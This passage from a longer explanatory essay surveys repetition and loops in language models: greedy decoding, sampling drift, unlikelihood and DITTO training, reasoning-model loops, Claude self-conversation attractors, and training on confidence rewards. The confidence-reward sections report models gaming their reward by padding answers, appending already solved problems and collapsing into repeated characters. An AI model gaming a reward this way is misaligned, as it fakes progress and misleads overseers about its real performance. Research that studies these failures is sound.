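These experiments each follow one or a few models. Vera Zúñiga compared 17 finished models from different developers with a simple test. A program gives the model two random tokens, takes the most probable next token, then gives the model only the latest two tokens and repeats. Zúñiga ran this from 96 starting points per model and counted the runs that ended with the model predicting the same token forever. In eight of the 17 models, a large share of the runs ended this way on one dominant token.

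The Pythia and GPT-Neo models were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, but all four Pythia models in the comparison got stuck and none of the three GPT-Neo models did. The Pythia models ranged from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion. Most of the models in both families tended toward the same token, the newline. In the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, 54% of the runs reached this token and none stayed there, while in the Pythia model with 160 million, 43% reached it and practically all of those stayed.

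So a model's size and training text do not determine whether it gets stuck in this test. Vera Zúñiga does not know what does, since the two families also differ in their tokens, the order of their training text and other details. Two versions of one Pythia model, trained with and without near-duplicate documents, gave almost the same result (46% and 43%). But the version without duplicates was trained on its smaller collection about one and a half times, which brings back some of the repetition.

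The test also differs greatly from the South Crater example. The model gets only two tokens of context, and the effect mostly disappears when it gets more. With 16 tokens, four of six models no longer got stuck. A sentence loop depends on a long context, and Vera Zúñiga does not claim that the test predicts loops in generated text. The controlled experiments by Li and colleagues therefore remain the best evidence about causes, although they used small models and couldn't separate the effect of the data from that of the copying mechanism.

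### Sampling and the opposite drift

Greedy text becomes more predictable as it goes on, while sampled text becomes less predictable. Cao measured this in four families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, 5,000 of each, for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the models' average surprisal stayed roughly constant or fell slightly over the course of a document. When they sampled their own text, the entropy of the next-token distribution rose with nearly every step.

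Both drifts occur because a model learns from human text but generates from its own output. Greedy decoding fills the context with very probable tokens, which make the next ones even more predictable. When sampling draws an improbable token, the model's next predictions tend to become less certain, so more improbable tokens follow.

Cao uses a simplified model to explain why more training data helps so little. Suppose generation goes wrong whenever it produces a token that the model saw only once in training. The chance of this depends on how common rare tokens are. In many texts, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rᵅ, where r is its rank in order of frequency. With m training tokens, the chance of drawing a token seen only once is then proportional to m raised to the power 1/α − 1. For computer code, α is about 1.5, so ten times as much data reduces the chance by about half.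 For stories, α is about 1.1, and the same increase reduces the chance by only a fifth. This roughly agrees with Cao's measurements, in which the mismatch between a model's entropy and its loss on human text shrank moderately with size for code and hardly at all for prose.

Lowering the temperature reduces entropy but raises the surprisal of human text, because the model then gives too little probability to much of what people write. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, has the same two effects. In the largest Qwen2.5 models, it pushed entropy below the level that would match human text. This pattern did not hold in every model family, but it suggests why a tuned chatbot can write long, coherent answers and why its answers can sound alike.

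### Changing the decoder

Some remedies change how the program picks tokens without changing the model. The bluntest is n-gram blocking, which prevents the program from repeating any run of a set number of words, say three. This stops loops but also blocks legitimate repetition, so a report on the Bank of England could use the bank's full name only once.

Sampling only from the more probable tokens avoids loops and most of the drift. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a mathematical reason for this in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Discarding all tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur in that place, even though the model's probabilities are slightly wrong. But a decoder that discards too many tokens comes close to greedy decoding, and loops return. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, sampling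 at a temperature of 0.9 led to loops in 0.66% of passages, while sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7 led to loops in 8.9%.

Sima and colleagues use a theorem that Mark Kac proved in 1947 to link repetition to entropy. In a random process whose statistics stay the same over time, the average wait until a sequence returns is one divided by its probability. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a particular run of ten tosses with six heads has a probability of 0.0012, so it returns after 837 tosses on average. For a coin that lands heads 97% of the time, a run of ten heads returns after 1.4 tosses on average. Higher entropy therefore means longer waits. They prove that, if the text must keep a certain average probability under the model, sampling with a suitable temperature gives the most entropy. They propose an algorithm that adjusts the temperature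 as the text grows, and report that it repeats less than the usual methods.

However, their analysis leaves out the main cause of self-reinforcing sentence loops, which is the influence of one token on later probabilities. It takes the model's probabilities at each step as given because this influence is too hard to describe mathematically.

### Retraining the model

Other remedies change the model's probabilities. Welleck and colleagues attribute repetition to the training objective, which rewards good prediction of the next token but takes no account of the resulting text as a whole. They add an unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a token the model should avoid. This loss is 0.15 bits when p = 0.1 and 3.3 bits when p = 0.9. In one version, the tokens to avoid are those that have already occurred in the passage, except for the correct next token. In another, the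 model generates text, and the loss penalises every token that belongs to a repeated phrase. This reduces repetition, but a penalty on repetition should do so whatever the cause, so the result does not prove that the objective caused it.

Xu and colleagues designed DITTO, a training method, to undo the self-reinforcement effect. It takes a sentence from the training text, repeats it until the model's context is full, and trains the model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. The loss is −log(1 − |pₙ − λpₙ₋₁|), where pₙ is the probability of a token in the n-th repetition and pₙ₋₁ is its probability one repetition earlier. With λ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. Half of the training steps still use the ordinary loss, so that the model keeps learning from normal text.

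The comparison used text that models of the same design generated with greedy decoding. MAUVE is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text.

| Training | Repeated four-word runs | Duplicate sentences | Perplexity on human text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, earlier tokens | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, earlier tokens and repeated phrases | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
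| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

The combined unlikelihood method removed the most repetition, but Xu and colleagues say that its continuations usually had little to do with their openings. When they repeated their experiment with the copied sentences, probabilities still rose with each copy in the models trained with the unlikelihood loss, but dropped rapidly in the model trained with DITTO. A language model can therefore learn to predict that something else will follow a repeated sentence. Training with DITTO also slightly improved the model's predictions of human text.

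With nucleus sampling, the differences in repetition nearly disappeared. Repeats made up 1.4% of four-word runs from the standard model and 0.98% from the DITTO model, compared with 1.1% in human text. Human judges still preferred the DITTO model's text in 65% of comparisons with the standard model, down from 84% with greedy decoding.

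## Repetition in reasoning models and in conversations between models

Sampling from the more probable tokens removed most loops from the text of older models. Loops have since become common again in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Most companies that publish such models recommend a fairly high temperature, because at low temperatures the chain of thought may repeat the same text endlessly.

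### Loop rates at low temperature

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They generated 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures, from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times. The table shows the results at temperature 0.

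| Model | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 4% |

All nine models looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose. Within each family, the larger models looped less. The two OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ, meaning they were trained on text that this larger model generated. The smaller of the two looped in 30% of its answers, although QwQ hardly ever looped. The same patterns appeared on a set of difficult science questions.

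Ordinary chat versions of Phi-4 and of one small Qwen model looped very little on the AIME problems, even though Pipis and colleagues required only half as many repeats to count a loop in these models. Reasoning text often goes back over earlier steps, which gives a model more repetition to learn from. The two Phi-4 reasoning models differ in that one had further training by reinforcement learning, which seems to have made little difference to looping.

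Most models looped more on the problems they found hardest, but the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier ones. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

### Errors in learning

A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, and illustrate this with a problem about sorting twelve letters into pairs. The 1.5-billion-parameter student correctly worked out the number of possible pairings, then repeatedly wrote that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the final loop began and had both models continue from there by greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. They also sampled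 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for the insights needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms, the first of which involves steps that are hard to learn. Suppose that at some point in a solution the training text continues with the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back over something already established 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn, but the student can't tell which of five possible steps is correct. They prove that the training loss is then lowest when the student gives each of the five steps a probability of 14% and keeps 30% for going back. Going back is the most probable single option, so under greedy decoding the student goes back, reaches the same point and goes back again.

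The next table applies temperature to these probabilities and compares the student with a model that has learned the training text perfectly.

| Temperature | Student goes back | Student takes the correct step | Perfect learner takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

A higher temperature makes the student go back less often, but it doesn't help the student identify the correct step. At any temperature, the correct step has at most a one-in-six chance of being chosen.

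Pipis and colleagues tested the mechanism by training a small model on an artificial puzzle, in which it must get from a start to a junction and then along one of five paths to a goal. The training examples are walks that return to the start with a probability of 0.3 at each step. As expected, the model could not learn which path to take, and under greedy decoding it went back and forth between the start and the junction. In a version where the training walks sometimes tried a wrong path, the model's answers at a temperature of 1 averaged 105.5 in length, compared with 24.8 for a perfect learner.

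The second mechanism does not need a hard step. In another version of the puzzle, the training walks choose among the five paths at random, so a perfect learner would give each path a 20% probability. The trained model came close to this, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. It ranked the same path first on consecutive visits to the junction in 96.7% of cases, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same few paths. Changing the training walks to favour untried paths reduced this figure to 61.6% and brought accuracy close to 100%. Without that change, answers at a temperature of 1 averaged 44.7 in length, compared with 27.7 for a perfect learner.

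Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap. It works fairly well when the errors are small, as in the second mechanism, and less well when they are large. The results on the contest problems are consistent with this, since a high temperature removed most loops but the students still wrote much longer solutions than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues suggest training students with hints at the points in the teacher's text that the students find hard, but they have not tested this.

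### How a loop becomes harder to leave

At the start of a loop, the model's probabilities look fairly normal, but the probability of its top choice then rises towards 1. This is the self-reinforcement effect again. As discussed in the previous section, one possible cause is a few endlessly repetitive documents in the training text.

Pipis and colleagues tested this cause by making one training walk in a thousand go back and forth between the start and the junction forever. The trained model's probability of going back then rose quickly towards 1 during a loop, and the model escaped from loops less often. So a very small amount of endless repetition in the training text is enough to produce strong self-reinforcement.

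### A benchmark of loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this account. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause loops, including long division, square roots, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. They distinguish number loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The table shows some of their results.

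| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3, 8 billion (distilled) | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
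| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7 billion (not a reasoning model) | 19.0% | 0.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Duan and colleagues ran the commercial models, which date from 2025, with default settings but chose the settings for the open models, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. The commercial models still looped on a set of problems designed to cause loops, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 never looped on the 2025 AIME problems.

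Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. The Qwen3 totals support their finding on size. But statement loops are rarer in larger models in both the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families, as Pipis and colleagues would expect, while number loops show no such trend. R1-0528-Qwen3 shows that a distilled model can be fairly stable. This does not refute the argument about errors in learning, which compares a student with its teacher rather than with other models of its size.

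The two papers reach the same conclusion about temperature. Raising it, which makes the output more random, made loops rarer on LoopBench, but number loops persisted even at a temperature of 1. Duan and colleagues add that a high temperature often makes reasoning less accurate.

Duan and colleagues also found that when a loop begins, the entropy of the next-token distribution drops sharply towards zero, and the model's internal activity becomes almost identical from one cycle to the next. Before a statement loop, the sentences repeat the same points in different words. Many begin with words such as "But" or "Wait", where the model's next token is especially uncertain. A comparison of 50 answers that looped with 50 that did not showed that these words were most concentrated just before the repetition began. They take this as a sign of an impasse, in which the model has no solution but keeps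 generating new attempts. Number loops are instead triggered mainly by the length of the calculation.

### Repetition as a fallback

The previous section's finding that models fall back on repetition when they lack the knowledge to continue comes from Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*. They asked models for more facts than exist. One prompt introduces a list of the 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. After the fifth, a model that keeps to the format has to repeat a colour or invent one. Their main test used 95 such questions, with greedy decoding.

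The smaller models in the Pythia family mostly repeated earlier answers, while the larger ones gave more correct answers but also invented more facts. Longer training and instruction tuning also shifted models from repetition to invention. On questions about made-up people, invented facts accounted for about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones, and none of these models abstained.

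Ivgi and colleagues found the reverse order within a single text. A model first gives correct facts, then invents some, then rewords earlier ones, and finally repeats itself exactly. Raising the temperature of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model made it repeat itself less, but it also invented more and gave fewer correct answers. Loop rates do not reflect this drawback of sampling, because an invented fact is harder to notice than a repeated one.

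The newer studies support the link between repetition and uncertainty. Most reasoning models loop more on harder problems, and statement loops often follow an impasse. But stronger models do not always repeat less. Reasoning models are generally better at mathematics than instruction-tuned models of the same size, yet on LoopBench statement loops occur almost entirely in reasoning models. It seems that what a model falls back on also depends on its training text, and that for a reasoning model the easiest thing to write next is often another check of an earlier step.

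Repetition also remains a problem in models given a narrow task. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested how models transcribe images of documents, using 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese. They counted a transcription as degenerate if it repeated itself and ran to the length limit. This happened on 22% of pages with DeepSeek-OCR, a model built for this task, and on 34% with Gemma 3, a general model with 4 billion parameters.

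Cardoso and colleagues then trained several models, first on example transcriptions and then with preference training, using degenerate outputs as examples to avoid. For Gemma 3, the rate fell to 16% after the first step and 4% after the second. Their two released models reached 0.4% and 0.2%, or two pages and one page out of 496. The researchers work for the company that makes these two models, and the benchmark is their own. They give no rates for the commercial models they compared, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

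The first step did not always help. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, it raised the rate from 0.6% to 3.2%, and preference training then lowered it only to 1.4%. The rates are averages over all pages, so they can't show whether hard-to-read pages cause the loops, as the fallback account predicts.

### What a retreat from uncertainty adds to the comparison

In the original objection, a creature goes into the dark room because the room is predictable. A model may instead repeat itself because it does not know how to continue. If so, loops should start more often at hard points in a text than at easy ones, which makes the comparison easier to test. The evidence from reasoning models mostly fits this prediction, except for the Phi-4 models.

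Pipis and colleagues call their first mechanism "risk aversion", but the student model does not accept a smaller expected gain in return for more certainty, as a risk-averse person would. It divides its probability among steps that it cannot tell apart, and greedy decoding picks the largest share. With sampling at a temperature of 1, the same student would take one of the five steps 70% of the time.

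Agents that minimise expected free energy also treat uncertainty differently from greedy decoding. The agent in the snow example leaves its room because it does not know whether it will find snow or grass, and a trip would settle the question. In greedy decoding, uncertainty about the next step lowers the probability of each possible step, whether or not taking that step would resolve the uncertainty. A model that repeats itself at a hard point therefore lacks the kind of score that makes such an agent explore, one that improves with what the agent expects to learn.

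### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Conversations between two copies of a model can also become repetitive, even without a difficult problem to solve. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (May 2025), which describes the company's tests of the new models, gives an example. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them only a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom".

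In 90–100% of the conversations, the two copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or nearly empty messages. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, where an attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. It says the behaviour emerged without intentional training.

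Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" occurred in all of them, an average of 96 times, and "eternal" in almost all, an average of 54 times. The conversations mostly repeated themes and vocabulary, whereas the South Crater loop repeated a sentence exactly. But one conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

The state also appeared when Claude had a task. In automated tests of its behaviour, some of which gave it harmful tasks, about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one of these tests, another program tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude began by listing the parts of a hidden criminal network and ended with short lines in the style of Zen poetry.

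When Anthropic allowed the two copies to end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual stage. This counts against the idea that Claude was steering towards that stage, because it could have continued. The conversations that the copies could not end resemble the request for 25 Olympic colours. Both require more text than there is material for, and the model fills the space with variations on what it has already written. The 13% figure fits this explanation less well, since those conversations had a task, although they were also long.

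*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes the same experiment with later models, again using 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Its figures appear to come from bar charts, so they are approximate.

| Model | Typical ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
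| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Messages shrink to single emojis | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Messages shrink to single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Messages shrink to single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of being unable to finish | 55% |

According to the summary, the bliss ending disappears from the 4.5 models onwards. The conversations still tend to wind down or become repetitive, so the spiritual content seems to have been specific to certain models and the repetition more general. The Mythos Preview conversations stay coherent, and in many of them the two copies write something together, such as a sonnet, before they start trying to end the conversation.

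It is unclear whether these conversations have low surprisal, because Anthropic's Claude 4 card gives neither their decoding rule nor any probabilities. The 200 conversations differed considerably (for example, only 42.5% contained the folded-hands emoji), which suggests sampling, since greedy decoding normally produces the same conversation from the same prompt. But differences between the prompts could also explain some of the variation.

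*The Bliss Attractor as Entropy Minimum*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that token entropy falls steadily as the conversation approaches the bliss state. This is plausible for a long run of identical emojis but less obvious for the poetic stage, since Cao found that entropy tends to rise as a model samples its own text, although instruction tuning lowers it. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities could test this by comparing the average surprisal of each turn with that of conversations of the same length about an ordinary subject.

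## Language models trained to be more certain

The loops described so far are by-products of how a program picks tokens and what a model learned from its training text. SMiRL agents, by contrast, were rewarded for low surprise, and since 2025 researchers have trained language models with a similar reward. The model writes solutions to problems and is rewarded for its own confidence in each one, whether or not the solution is correct. This is the closest experimental test of the dark-room objection on language models, because the training selects directly for low surprise.

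### Two measures of confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called Intuitor. It uses 7,500 mathematics problems from a collection called MATH, and the model samples seven solutions to each. A program scores each solution, subtracts the average of the seven scores and divides by their standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of above-average solutions more probable and those of below-average solutions less probable. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original probabilities. This kind of training usually relies on verified answers, and the score is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

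Intuitor replaces that score with self-certainty. At each token position, the program measures how far the model's distribution is from one that gives every token the same probability:

D(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log(V · p(v))

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p(v) is the probability of token v, and U is the uniform distribution. The self-certainty of a solution is the average of this quantity over its tokens.

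*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure in a method called RENT. The reward is the negative of the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each position, averaged over the solution. Since entropy is average surprisal, this reward trains the model almost literally to minimise surprise.

The two measures can give conflicting results. The table shows both for the tea example from the first section, assuming a vocabulary of only three words.

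| "hot" | "cold" | "ready" | Entropy in bits | Self-certainty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 2.85 |
| 0.98 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 0.14 | 4.74 |

Between the last two rows, entropy hardly changes, but self-certainty rises by two thirds because the model gives "ready" almost no probability in the last row. In a real vocabulary, nearly all tokens are improbable at each step, so self-certainty depends mostly on how low the model sets their probabilities.

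### Benchmark gains

Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with training on verified answers. The table shows the percentage of problems two models solved on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (500 problems from the MATH test set) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks).

| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | No training | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 |
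| | Verified answers | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 |
| | Self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | No training | 75.1 | 67.4 | 22.0 |
| | Verified answers | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 |
| | Self-certainty | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 |

The models learned about as well from their own confidence as from correct answers. Intuitor improved a 3-billion-parameter model's result on the programming tasks by 65%, while training on verified answers brought no improvement.

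Prabhudesai and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models. RENT raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME contest. They also ran Intuitor on this model, and it averaged 55.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for RENT.

Some of these gains may come from better formatting, since a program that marks answers needs to find them in the expected place. Prabhudesai and colleagues checked this by training the same models with a reward for correct format only. RENT beat that reward in 22 of 24 comparisons on four of the benchmarks, but on those four the models were trained on the test questions, without their answers. On GSM8K, the only benchmark with separate training questions, RENT beat the format reward with three models and lost to it with the other three.

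Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of them on confidence rewards. Most reported far lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations do, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a correctly tested untrained one. They argue that better prompts and settings could produce the same gains without any training. For example, Zhao and colleagues' smallest model solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems before training and 71.1% afterwards, but they had tested it with a chat-style prompt that it could barely follow, and its initial answers were largely repetitive nonsense.

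This example also counts against a simple version of the dark-room prediction. The model tended to repeat itself at first, and rewarding its self-certainty made its output less repetitive.

### Stopping early and padding

Zhao and colleagues also tried rewards closer to plain surprisal, but these went wrong. A reward for low total surprisal favours stopping early, and a reward for low average surprisal favours padding. Suppose a full solution has 100 tokens with a surprisal of 0.5 bits each, or 50 bits in total. Stopping after 10 tokens cuts the total to 5 bits. Finishing the solution and adding 100 very predictable tokens at 0.05 bits each raises the total to 55 bits but lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.28 bits per token.

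When the reward was the log-probability of the whole answer, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped. GPT-2 similarly tended to end the text at once under a thorough search for probable text. When the reward was the average log-probability per token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote longer and longer answers, and its performance also fell. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) describes a third kind of reward, which adds a positive amount for every token, so a model gains both by being certain and by being verbose.

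Self-certainty is also an average, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model learned to raise it by adding text. In one experiment, a frozen copy of the original model computed the self-certainty scores. At about the 100th update, the model in training began to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. Its answers became much longer, and its accuracy on test problems collapsed.

To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues had the current version of the model compute the scores, so the scoring changed as the model did. Training in the same setting then remained stable. However, updating the scorer may not be enough. When they moved to a model with 7 billion parameters, it would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and training strengthened the tendency. They stopped it with a simpler prompt, smaller updates and sixteen solutions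 per problem instead of seven.

### Collapse

Zhao and colleagues also tested the entropy reward on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Intuitor had made much less repetitive. After a few updates, the model wrote the same character over and over, whatever the question. The researchers had predicted this, because looping text has low entropy. If one of the seven solutions to a problem is a loop, it gets the highest score, so training makes loops more common in the next batch. Once all seven are loops, the algorithm has no better solution to reinforce.

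Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no such collapse. Their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 54.8% to 59.7% on MATH500 under the same kind of reward, and they report that accuracy rose together with confidence. The most likely reason for the difference is that their model had been instruction-tuned and the one that collapsed had not. They concede that a model can be confidently wrong, and that such errors could make the method "fail catastrophically".

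A better starting point may only postpone the problem. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a similar level under both rewards, then declined steadily under the entropy reward but held under Intuitor.

Later work also casts doubt on Intuitor's stability. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with Intuitor. All three improved at first and then deteriorated. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on the test problems fell from 73.43% to zero. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also ended at zero accuracy, although Zhao and colleagues had seen the same model improve throughout training.

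The fall was smaller in another comparison by Lu and colleagues, where Intuitor dropped from 69.7% to 62.7%. They were testing a competing method of their own and used different settings from Zhao and colleagues. Intuitor seems to be sensitive to its settings. Zhao and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model improved briefly and then deteriorated when the updates were three times as large as those they settled on.

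Lu and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show how the same reward can first help and then harm. The model answers a question by choosing one of three branches, only one of which is correct. At first, it usually takes a wrong branch where it is uncertain about what comes next. It is more certain on the correct branch, and most certain on another wrong branch that it hardly ever takes. The table below shows how the reward shifts probability towards the branches where the model is more certain. The last row applies their formula at a later point in training.

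| Stage | Uncertain, wrong | Fairly certain, correct | Very certain, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Best accuracy | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Later | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

Early on, the model improves because the correct branch displaces the uncertain one. If training continues, the very certain wrong branch displaces both. Lu and colleagues say they greatly simplified the process, and the example shows only that training can go this way. But the example fits their measurements, and it involves no repetition.

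The models trained with Intuitor became somewhat more repetitive. Between the best and last versions, the share of an answer taken up by its most frequent word rose from 9.07% to 11.53%. In one case, the final model repeatedly listed and checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had already worked out that 284/2 = 142. Its average self-certainty on this problem was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the best version. This repeated checking resembles the checking that precedes loops in reasoning models, but it is far from an endless loop.

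Lu and colleagues' own method requires broader evidence of confidence. It ranks the tokens of each solution by certainty, compares solutions at ten levels of that ranking, and counts one as better only if it wins at eight or more. A solution earns a reward if it beats at least three quarters of its competitors. By the end of training, the Qwen3 model solved 71% of its training problems with this method, compared with 25% under Intuitor. The reward still depends on the model's own certainty, so confident errors remain possible. *Two is better than one* (2026) likewise attributes collapse mainly to uncontrolled entropy minimisation, and combines several rewards to prevent it.

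*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that rewarding confidence in writing tasks pushes models towards common, formulaic phrases and makes their text less varied. Entropy can also fall without a reward for confidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training on verified answers can make a model's entropy very low even while its reasoning improves. As entropy falls, the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

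### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that training pretrained models to be much more certain made their greedy text less repetitive. If certainty itself caused repetition, the text should have become more repetitive. They trained the models on only 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, and went through the passages 20 times, until the models predicted almost every token in them correctly and with near certainty. Developers normally avoid such overfitting.

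Carlsson and colleagues then had the models continue 300 openings from Wikipedia, fiction and news by greedy decoding. Three people compared each continuation with the original human text. The table shows how often they preferred the model's text or judged it equally good, for passages of 256 tokens. The last two columns give the share of distinct tokens among the final 96 tokens, which was 73.8% for human text.

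| Model | Preference, original | Preference, hyperfitted | Distinct tokens, original | Distinct tokens, hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 4.9% | 34.3% | 17.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 17.1% | 45.2% | 32.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.6% | 42.9% | 34.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 34.4% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 61.6% |

Greedy decoding from the hyperfitted models also beat nucleus sampling from the original models. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama had a preference score of 38.5% with sampling.

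Training made these models much more certain. On unseen human text, the average entropy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's predictions fell from 3.47 to 1.46 bits, and the average probability of its top token rose from 48% to 74%. But its certainty was often misplaced. Its perplexity on the same text rose from 13.1 to 103, an increase in average surprisal from about 3.7 to 6.7 bits per token. In one example, a hyperfitted model gave "Manchester" a probability near zero, but once the text contained that word, it gave "United" a probability of 92.8%. Neither word occurs in the fiction it had trained on.

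The models rarely recited the 2,000 training passages, though they could have avoided loops that way. Fewer than 2% of the texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the passages. When Carlsson and colleagues blocked such copying, the preference scores changed by less than two percentage points.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a model can become more certain without repeating itself any less. Lowering the temperature, for example, can make the distribution arbitrarily sharp, but the top token stays the same and so does the greedy text. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.75 to a word it has already used, and another gives 0.75 to a new word that fits. If the remaining probabilities are the same, the two distributions have equal entropy, but only the first model repeats itself. Hyperfitting must therefore have changed which token ranks first. Carlsson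 and colleagues hypothesize that training to a very low loss teaches a model to rank acceptable tokens at the top. Their data do not explain much of the change. Training on the same passages in a different order altered about 30% of the top choices.

Carlsson and colleagues also hyperfitted a model that generates small images token by token. Hyperfitting improved its greedily decoded images, which had contained repetitive patterns. They conclude that repetition does not come from the repetitiveness of natural language. The image result is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because images also contain a lot of repetition, such as large areas of one colour. It does show that the problem is not specific to words.

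### When a certain model ends up in a dark room

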